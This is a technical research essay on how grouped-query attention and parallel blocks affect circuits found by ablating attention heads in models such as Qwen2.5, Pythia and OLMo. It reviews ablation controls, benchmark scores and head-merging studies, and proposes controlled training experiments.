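Within each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the same layer 0 group was decisive for both IOI and factual recall: key-value head 1 in the 1.5B model and key-value head 0 in the 7B model. Tracking two names in a sentence has little in common with recalling that Marie Curie was born in Poland, so a group that both tasks depend on may do some general processing that nearly every task needs.

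One of Xu's tasks was to continue sequences such as days of the week. In OLMo 1B, an open model with MHA and sequential blocks, five heads looked like the circuit for this task based on their attention patterns. All five were in layer 0, and ablating them reduced accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, to zero. But ablating five other heads chosen at random from layer 0 also reduced it by 57.5 points on average (standard deviation 18.1). Xu concludes that random heads from the same layer are a weak control in layer 0, because removing almost any five of them does serious damage.

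Five heads make up just under a third of that layer in OLMo. One group makes up half of a layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a quarter in Qwen2.5-7B. Venkatesh's control was a randomly chosen head in a middle layer, and removing it did no harm. The control shows that layer 0 is special, but not that the chosen group is special within it. The 1.5B model has only one other group in that layer for comparison.

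Pythia may lack a layer-0 bottleneck because of its parallel blocks, whatever its attention design. Its layer-0 MLP depends only on the current token, so removing layer-0 heads doesn't affect it. In Qwen2.5, the first MLP reads the output of the layer-0 heads, so zeroing their values changes what it computes at every position, and all later layers receive the result. To check this inside Qwen2.5, an analyst could remove the group while giving the first MLP its normal input, and see how much of the damage remains.

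Some evidence suggests that the ablation did more than cause a general breakdown. A model that had lost all information about the names should have a logit difference near zero, as Qwen2.5-7B did after the ablation (0.08). In the 1.5B model the difference fell to −1.03, so the wrong name now had a clearly higher logit than the right one. The model had therefore kept some information about the names, though perhaps only a bias towards the one that occurs twice. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the same ablation would help to show whether the damage was general or specific to the circuit.

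Models without GQA can also have a small, decisive set of heads in layer 0. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), Xu removed five layer-0 heads from OLMo 1B, where every head has its own keys and values, and the loss on an induction task rose by 1.85. Removing all 16 heads in the layer raised it by 1.78, and removing five random ones raised it by 0.60 on average. The model was right only 1% of the time before any ablation, so this is weak evidence about induction, but it shows that a few heads can account for a whole layer's effect.

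IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B is the case that looks most like a task circuit. Its decisive group is in layer 23, the last layer, where heads can promote a name almost directly.

### Contradictions in the factual results

Venkatesh reports in the table and one sentence that a single removal is enough to destroy factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but gives the number as eight a few sentences later. Ties in the ranking of heads could plausibly explain the higher number. The top head was head 7 in layer 4, the first of a group of seven. If all seven were tied, the first removal would remove the whole group, the next six would change nothing, and the eighth would hit a new group. Eight removals would then mean two groups, or 14 query heads, which fits the paper's description of a "dual bottleneck" in layers 0 and 4.

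Venkatesh also claims, based on three models, that factual circuits collapse abruptly into a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. According to the table, the number of removals stays the same and only the location moves, from layer 4 to layer 0, but according to the text, the number drops from two groups to one.

The other contradiction is about which heads were ablated in layer 0. According to a table caption, accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 0.017 after *all* the layer's heads were ablated, but according to the text, it fell to 0.017 after ablating key-value head 1 alone. The first ablation would remove 12 query heads and the second would remove 6, or 28 and 7 in the 7B model. If the caption is right, the result shows only that the model cannot recall facts without any attention in its first layer, not whether recall is concentrated in particular heads within that layer.

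### Circuit benchmarks on models with GQA

Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark covers IOI in GPT-2 small and in three models with GQA. It replaces activations with those from a similar prompt instead of zeroing them. This avoids much of the layer-0 problem, because both prompts need the same general processing and the replacement tests only the effect of the difference between them.

One of its scores, CMD, measures how far circuits of various sizes fall short of the full model's behaviour, or overshoot it. Zero is best. The table combines scores from Mueller and colleagues with those from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*:

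| Method, IOI task | GPT-2 small (MHA) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (GQA) | Gemma 2 2B (GQA) | Llama 3.1 8B (GQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| improved edge selection (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| scoring whole paths (2025) | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

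With the best methods, GPT-2 small scores in the middle of the GQA models, so the scores do not separate the two designs. But CMD is not very sensitive to concentration, because it is an area over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and most of that range is large circuits. A circuit that does nothing until it has 2% of the edges (about 3,600 in Qwen2.5-0.5B), and is then perfect, scores only about 0.014 worse than one that is perfect at 0.1%.

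The results in the last two rows fit a one-head circuit less well. Both methods test one edge or path at a time, which should work well when a single component is responsible for the behaviour. They worked on GPT-2 small but did poorly on Qwen2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples, so this is only weak evidence against a one-head circuit.

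### Differences that do not follow the attention design

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both use GQA, so a pattern caused by GQA should appear in both. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall in 17 models, including both families. They blocked the output of either attention or the MLPs in five consecutive layers, at the last token of the subject. Blocking early attention substantially impaired recall in most Qwen2.5 models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Llama-3.2-1B, as in most GPT models, early MLPs mattered more than early attention.

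This agrees with Venkatesh that early attention is important for facts in Qwen2.5, but it counts against GQA as the reason, because the Llama models also use GQA. There were two exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the blocking test, and GPT-2 Large, which has MHA, showed a clear contribution from early attention in another test. DeepSeek's distilled models generally behaved like the Qwen or Llama models they started from. Choe and colleagues do not identify the cause, but suggest that tokenization of the subject might contribute.

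Models with MHA also differ widely from one another. Xu's three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE (a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs), all have separate keys and values for every head, so none of them can show what GQA does. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, nearly all of the induction effect came from 2 heads in OLMo 1B, 4 in OLMoE and 6 to 11 in Pythia 1B. Pythia's count is 3 to 5.5 times OLMo's, which is comparable to the reported 22 against 6 (a ratio of about 3.7). However, accuracy on this task was below 5% in all three models.

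Xu found that Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE each relied most on a different type of head for IOI. Ablating previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points but raised OLMo's by 6. S-inhibition heads mattered most in OLMo, and name movers mattered most in OLMoE. It is therefore doubtful that Pythia represents MHA models in general.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison without using a task. They correlated the strength of the links between heads, computed from the weights, with how often the heads were active together. In GPT-2 small, this correlation was highest in the middle and late layers, at 0.20. In Pythia-160M, it was 0.40 in the early layers and slightly negative in the late ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was also highest in the early layers, at 0.17, and fell to 0.01. On this measure, Llama, which uses GQA, resembles Pythia more than GPT-2 does. Li and colleagues attribute the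 contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia mainly to training and describe their architectures as nearly identical. They mention the difference in position encoding but not Pythia's parallel blocks.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports ablations of single query heads in a Qwen model with 32 query heads per layer. At one token position, replacing a single head's output with its average changed the model's preference for the right answer by at most 0.11. A search through all 640 heads in layers 0 to 19 found none that belonged to the circuit, although those heads mattered when ablated together. Ablating single query heads thus revealed no early bottleneck here, but this doesn't directly conflict with Venkatesh's result, because the task, the position and the type of ablation all differ.

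### Heads that retrieve from long texts

Other work on GQA models looks for heads that fetch information from far back in a long text, to save memory by storing fewer keys and values for the rest. *RazorAttention* (2024) describes finding these retrieval heads by repeating a string of about 2,500 random tokens four times. It keeps the 14% of heads with the strongest induction pattern, plus the 1% that attend most to earlier copies of the current token. *Not All Heads Matter* (2024) divides the memory among heads according to their importance, and reports an average benchmark score of 32.95 with a small cache and 32.90 with the full one.

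These results suggest that long-range retrieval depends on some heads much more than others. They don't measure how concentrated retrieval is, because the developers choose the cut-off. They also don't show that GQA increases concentration.

With GQA, a cache eviction method has to decide for a whole group of query heads at once. *PeekKV* points out that discarding a stored key and value frees memory only if every query head in the group can do without them. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) therefore averages attention over all the query heads that share a key.

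Averaging over a group's query heads is reasonable for managing memory, but it hides differences between the heads. Suppose one head in a group of four gives a token 80% of its attention and the other three give it none. The group's average is 20%, the same as if all four heads gave it 20%, even though only the first group has a specialist. An analyst can therefore use a list of "retrieval groups" to decide where to look, but still has to score the query heads separately.

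*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) argues that GQA greatly simplifies the analysis of heads because there are fewer keys and values to study. GQA does simplify the analysis of keys and values, but every query head still has its own attention pattern to explain.

### Explaining attention scores by features

Ablation shows that a head matters, but not why it attends where it does. Anthropic's method for answering that question starts from features, which are directions in the residual stream that tend to stand for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained for the purpose, rewrites each stream vector as a sum of a few features plus an error. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, substitute these sums into the formula for the attention score.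 With $a_p$ for the strength of feature $p$ and $v_p$ for its direction, and leaving out the bias, error and rotary terms, the score becomes

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} \sum_{p \,\text{at}\, i}\; \sum_{q \,\text{at}\, j} a_p\, a_q\, \big(W_Q^h v_p\big)^\top \big(W_K^{g(h)} v_q\big)$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, one from the attending token and one from the token it attends to. The method also uses each head's OV circuit and attention pattern to calculate how much that head contributes to a connection between two features.

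This formula needs no change for shared keys. Kamath and colleagues describe the method for standard attention and expect its basic premise to extend to all the common variants that they know of. With GQA, $W_K^{g(h)} v_q$ is the same for every head in a group, so an analyst can compute it once and reuse it, but must still list the feature pairs separately for each query head.

Grouped-query attention does change how heads are interpreted and tested. All the heads in a group read key features through the same matrix, so similar key-side features in their lists are weak evidence that the heads do the same job. The query-side features are more informative.

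Researchers often test an explanation by editing a feature. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of selected heads only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names instead. In a model with GQA, the same edit to a shared key would affect every head in the group, so limiting it to selected heads requires a separate copy of the key for each head. Query-side edits don't require this because each head already has its own queries.

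Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of the heads to get this effect, apparently because later heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, editing fewer than half as many heads was enough. Induction in Haiku therefore involves more than one head, but they don't describe how Haiku's heads share keys, so this result isn't evidence for or against GQA concentrating circuits.

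In another of their examples, Haiku evaluates a statement about a banana's colour. Some heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour is right, and others attend to it if the colour is wrong. The same pair of features, yellow and banana, raises the scores of one set and lowers those of the other. A head from one set could share a key-value head with a head from the other, because $W_Q^h$ alone can reverse the sign of each term.

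### Specialisation within a group

Heads in a group can specialise in where they attend and what they write, but they all read the same parts of the stream from other tokens. It is less clear how much heads in trained models do specialise. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues found that the correlation in head activity was about twice as high within groups as between them, but the within-group correlation was 0.36, far below what duplicate heads would show. They stress that such correlations cannot distinguish a direct interaction from a shared input.

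*Beyond Uniform Query Distribution* (2024) reports a stronger effect in vision transformers. With GQA, heads in the same group had highly similar outputs, while with MHA no two heads' outputs stood out as similar. The paper suggests this similarity may be one reason GQA loses some accuracy. Similar outputs could come from similar attention patterns or from the shared values, and only similar patterns would mean that the heads had failed to specialise.

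In the Qwen model studied in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, heads 25 and 26 in layer 23 both carry information about the class of the sentence in question. If the model has eight key-value heads per layer, as Qwen3 8B does, these two heads share one, while heads 10 and 13 in layer 22, which have different roles, do not. This is suggestive, but four heads are too few to show a pattern.

Query heads in a group can do different things, and in Llama 3.1 8B their activity is related but not identical. But none of these studies separates a group's effect on a task into the effects of its query heads, so it is not known whether a group usually contains one specialized head, several heads with the same function, or several with different functions. This is also unknown for the layer-0 groups that Venkatesh found to be decisive.

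## Testing whether a difference comes from the design

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ both in block type and in whether attention heads share keys and values, so even if they had been trained on identical data, we couldn't tell which feature caused a difference in their circuits. A sound test needs two models that differ in a single feature. The analyst also has to decide in advance what counts as a head and measure how much circuits vary between training runs of the same design.

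### Matching the models

Both models need the same tokenizer, position encoding and number of training tokens, and the same training text in the same order. Size is harder to match because a design change can alter depth, parameter count and computation by different amounts. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers need MLPs. The standard model's loss was 0.47 nats (the usual unit of loss) lower at equal depth, but only 0.26 lower at equal training computation. An analyst should therefore choose what to match before seeing any results.

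For parallel blocks, it hardly matters whether the comparison matches depth, parameters or computation. If the parallel and sequential models both have two norms per layer, as Pythia does, their weight matrices have the same shapes, so all three match. The two models can even start from the same random weights.

GQA removes parameters. With the shape of GPT-2 small, going from 12 key-value heads to two saves

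$$2 \times (12 - 2) \times 64 \times 768 = 983{,}040$$

weights per layer, or about 14% of the layer. Widening the MLP from 3,072 to 3,712 neurons would replace them exactly, but a wider MLP might take over work from the heads. The safest course is to train GQA models with both widths. If both differ from the MHA model in the same way, the parameter count is an unlikely explanation.

Training length matters because parts of a head settle at different times. Ndubuaku and colleagues found that query and key matrices took shape in the first quarter of training, while the matrices that carry content kept gaining rank for much longer. In an early checkpoint, the QK circuits could therefore be nearly finished while the OV circuits are still developing. Comparing several checkpoints helps, as does comparing at equal loss if one design learns more slowly.

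Before running one of their tests, Ndubuaku and colleagues also predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on a certain kind of web text, and a matched pair of models gave 0.040. Advance predictions are even more important in circuit studies, because a researcher can choose among many tasks, thresholds and search methods after seeing the results.

### Repeating the training

One run of each design can't show whether a difference comes from the design or from chance. *First Attentions Last* trained each model configuration only once, for lack of resources, so it is unclear whether the small perplexity gap between its sequential and parallel models is larger than the gap between two runs of the same design.

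Small models take little compute to train, so an analyst can repeat an experiment with several seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) trains four copies of a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, using different initial weights and batch orders. In the main copy, heads 1 and 4 of layer 0 are previous-token heads, and heads 6 and 7 of layer 1 are induction heads. Heads with the same numbers in another copy may have different roles, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. An analyst can instead compare how many heads have each role, which layers they are in, and how much the behaviour depends on them. A model like this can be used to test shared keys and values but not parallel blocks, because it has no MLPs.

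The number of runs needed depends on the size of the expected effect. Suppose the layer where a given step happens varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one layer. With $n$ runs of each design, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/n}$ layers, which is 0.63 for five runs and 0.35 for 16. At the usual 5% threshold, a test with 16 runs of each design would detect a true delay of one layer about 80% of the time, while a test with five would usually miss it.

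The search for circuits also adds noise. Repeating it on one trained model with new prompts shows how much of the variation between seeds comes from the search.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

Venkatesh's factual recall results for the two largest models show how much the unit matters. The evidence suggests that each removal in Qwen2.5 zeroed a value shared by seven query heads, and the table is based on that assumption. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, and Qwen2.5-7B has 112 key-value heads and 784 query heads.

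| Heads removed for 80% damage | Pythia-6.9B, facts it knew | Qwen2.5-7B, facts it knew | Pythia-6.9B, shared facts | Qwen2.5-7B, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in key-value heads | 4 | 1 | 93 | 1 |
| in query heads | 4 | 7 | 93 | 7 |
| as a share of all heads | 0.39% | 0.89% | 9.1% | 0.89% |

When each model is tested on the facts it knew, Qwen2.5's circuit has fewer key-value heads, but Pythia's has fewer query heads and is smaller as a share. When both are tested on the shared facts, Qwen2.5's circuit is smaller by every measure.

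Qwen2.5's circuit makes up the same share of the model's heads whether we count key-value heads (1 of 112) or query heads (7 of 784), but mixing the two units gives the wrong share. Dividing one key-value head by 784 query heads gives 0.13%, which would make the circuit look a third the size of Pythia's when it is more than twice as large.

Even correctly calculated percentages can differ in resolution. Zeroing whole groups in Qwen2.5-7B can never give a result below 0.89%, even if only one query head matters, whereas the minimum in Pythia-6.9B is 0.1%. The fairest comparison uses one query head as the unit in both models, with the same kind of ablation.

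Size also needs a baseline, since removing any part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, and define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. The random set has the same numbers of heads and MLPs as the circuit. This matters because MLPs were only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. A set drawn without regard to type would be almost all heads, and removing it would lower the score less.

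For these comparisons, the random set should also have the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit, because removing random layer-0 heads did so much harm in OLMo 1B. A group of query heads that share keys and values needs its own control. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads in two groups of six, so only two of the 924 possible sets of six heads are whole groups. If removing a real group does no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layer, the damage reflects how many heads were removed.

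### Converting a trained model

Training from scratch is the cleanest test, but converting an existing MHA model to GQA takes much less compute. Ainslie and colleagues average the key matrices and, separately, the value matrices in each group, then continue training for 5% of the original steps. Averaging worked better than keeping one head's matrices, which worked better than starting from random ones. The GQA version performed reasonably well even before the extra training, while the MQA version was useful only after it.

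Conversion is attractive for circuit analysis because every query head keeps its own query and output matrices, so an analyst can follow the same head from one design to the other. The trouble is that plain averaging can destroy heads for no good reason. Take two heads with

$$W_Q^2 = -W_Q^1, \qquad W_K^2 = -W_K^1$$

The signs cancel in the QK circuit, so the two heads attend identically, with or without rotary positions. But their average key matrix is zero, so after conversion both heads attend uniformly to every unmasked position.

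The example is extreme, but coordinates do differ between heads in trained models. In *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2024) recorded the keys and values of LLaMA2-7B on 262,144 tokens of web text and found that these vectors were almost orthogonal for most pairs of heads in a layer.

Heads with different query and key matrices can still read the same information, because each head can use its own coordinates. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) recommends comparing the products of these matrices, which don't depend on that choice. With all heads taken together, a third of the dimensions captured almost all of the product's energy, so the heads were largely using the same subspaces.

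Jin and colleagues therefore rotate each head's keys and values towards the others in its group before merging them. Because each head's basis is free to change, the rotation leaves the model's output unchanged, and it substantially increased the cosine similarity between heads. The next table shows average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tasks after merging and training, using the version of the method that minimises the distance between vectors.

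| Key-value heads | Merging neighbours | Aligning neighbours, then merging | Aligning, with groups chosen by value similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.6 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| 8 | 81.7 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 77.0 | 81.8 | 82.4 |

The original model with 32 key-value heads scored 85.5 after fine-tuning. With four key-value heads, alignment recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, and choosing better groups added little. Much of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from sharing was due to averaging vectors in mismatched coordinates. A circuit that breaks under plain averaging may break for the same reason.

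Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimised Grouped-Query Attention Mechanism for Transformers*, greatly improved accuracy in the same model by changing which heads were grouped, without first aligning the heads. With an average group size of four, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test was 29.0% when neighbouring heads were grouped and 36.5% when a search chose the groups, compared with 39.8% for MHA. Standard deviations over three runs were at most 0.4 points. The search favoured grouping heads with similar activations but also kept groupings that raised accuracy, so similarity may not explain all of the gain. It grouped keys and values separately and allowed groups of different sizes. Because the rule $g(h) = \lfloor h/r \rfloor$ no longer applies, an analyst of such a model needs one list of groups for keys and another for values.

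The table from Jin and colleagues also shows why a conversion study needs a second control. The models with 16 aligned key-value heads beat the MHA model, which is no evidence that sharing helps, because they had trained for five passes over the data and the MHA model for two. For circuits, I would be misleading to compare only the original and the final model. Five measurements separate the possible causes:

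1. Find the circuit in the original MHA model.
2. Rotate the heads and measure again. Every query head's effect should be the same, up to rounding.
3. Merge the keys and values and measure before any training, which shows what sharing breaks.
4. Train the merged model and measure what it repairs.
5. Give the original model the same extra training without merging, and compare it with the result of step 4.

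The extra training should use general text. Jin and colleagues trained on the same kinds of tasks they tested, and that training could change circuits for unrelated behaviour such as IOI.

Conversion can also separate the effects of sharing keys from those of sharing values. *More Value per Key* (2026) describes a method that merges matched pairs of key heads and leaves the value heads unchanged. If circuits become more concentrated when only the keys are shared, a bottleneck in the values can't be the reason.

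A converted model was first trained with MHA, so its circuits may differ from those of a model trained with shared keys and values from the start. Training history matters for MQA. When Ainslie and colleagues trained T5-Large with MQA from scratch, the loss often spiked, and the final models diverged as soon as they were fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. Converted MQA models were more stable.

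### Existing pairs of sequential and parallel models

Several groups have trained the same model with sequential and with parallel blocks. The two 774-million-parameter models in *First Attentions Last* were trained on the same text, which took 13.2 days for the sequential model and 8.6 for the parallel one. In *Ladder-Residual*, Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained sequential and parallel models for comparison, with 1.2 and 3.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. Sonkar and Baraniuk trained two pairs of text encoders, and the BERT pair is better matched because both versions had the same amount of training data. All three studies examined speed, loss, benchmark scores or the behaviour of whole layers, so a head-by-head comparison of such a pair would be new.

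Zhang and colleagues' own design offers another test of the same-layer edge. Number the attention and MLP modules in order, and write $h_i$ for module $i$ and $x_i$ for the stream after it. Then

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + h_{i+1}(x_{i-1})$$

Zhang and colleagues converted the upper half of Llama 3.1 8B to a design in which each module doesn't receive the output of the module just before it. As in a parallel block, an MLP doesn't receive the output of attention in its own layer. Attention also doesn't receive the output of the previous layer's MLP. After retraining on 3 billion tokens, the converted model performed about as well as the original. An analyst could check whether heads that acted through the MLP in their own layer before the conversion now act through a later one. A change in the heads' own behaviour would be harder to interpret, because the conversion also changes their input.

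### An experiment on parallel blocks

Joining word fragments is a good test task because attention has to fetch the first fragment before an MLP can combine it with the last. The experiment could use 16 pairs of models with the shape of GPT-2 small and rotary position embeddings. The models in each pair would have the same initial weights and training batches, and differ only in the MLP's input. Ten billion tokens should be enough, since name-mover heads appeared in Pythia before 8 billion. Each run would take about $7 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or several hours on one current data-centre GPU.

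Using pairs of words that share their last fragment, a researcher can find the layer whose attention output carries the most information about the first fragment. The researcher can then patch that output only where it enters one MLP at a time and record which MLP has the largest effect. In the sequential models, this isolates the edge from attention to the MLP in the same layer.

| Hypothesis | Sequential models | Parallel models |
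|---|---|---|
| The same-layer edge does the combining, and parallel models delay it | largest effect through the MLP in the same layer | same attention layer, with the combining MLP one layer later |
| The same-layer edge does the combining, and parallel models fetch earlier | largest effect through the MLP in the same layer | attention one layer earlier, with the combining MLP in the same place |
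| Later MLPs do the combining in both designs | little effect through the same layer's MLP | both steps in the same layers as in the sequential models |

If the parallel models fit none of these rows, for example because many heads and MLPs each do a small part, the design has changed the mechanism as well as its timing.

### An experiment on shared keys and values

One way to test the effect of sharing keys or values is to train four versions of a sequential model with 12 query heads per layer: one with separate keys and values, one with shared keys, one with shared values, and one with both shared. Where keys or values are shared, the query heads are split into two groups of six. Each version is trained with several seeds and tested on induction and indirect object identification (IOI).

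The first step is to remove query heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average, and count how many must be removed to lose 80% of the behaviour. The second step is to remove them six at a time. In the models with shared keys and values, each set of six is a real group of heads that share them. In the MHA model, the sets are sham groups, made by splitting each layer's heads at random into two sets of six. Each layer can be split in 462 ways, so the result should be averaged over many splits.

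| Hypothesis | Single query heads needed, both shared against MHA | Groups needed, real against sham |
|---|---|---|
| GQA concentrates a circuit in fewer heads | fewer | fewer or the same |
| GQA gathers a circuit's heads into the same groups | the same | fewer |
| The concentration comes from counting a group as one head | the same | the same |

Comparing the version that shares only keys with the one that shares only values then shows where any real effect comes from. If Venkatesh's explanation is right and the cause is a bottleneck in the shared values, the effect will appear when only values are shared but not when only keys are.
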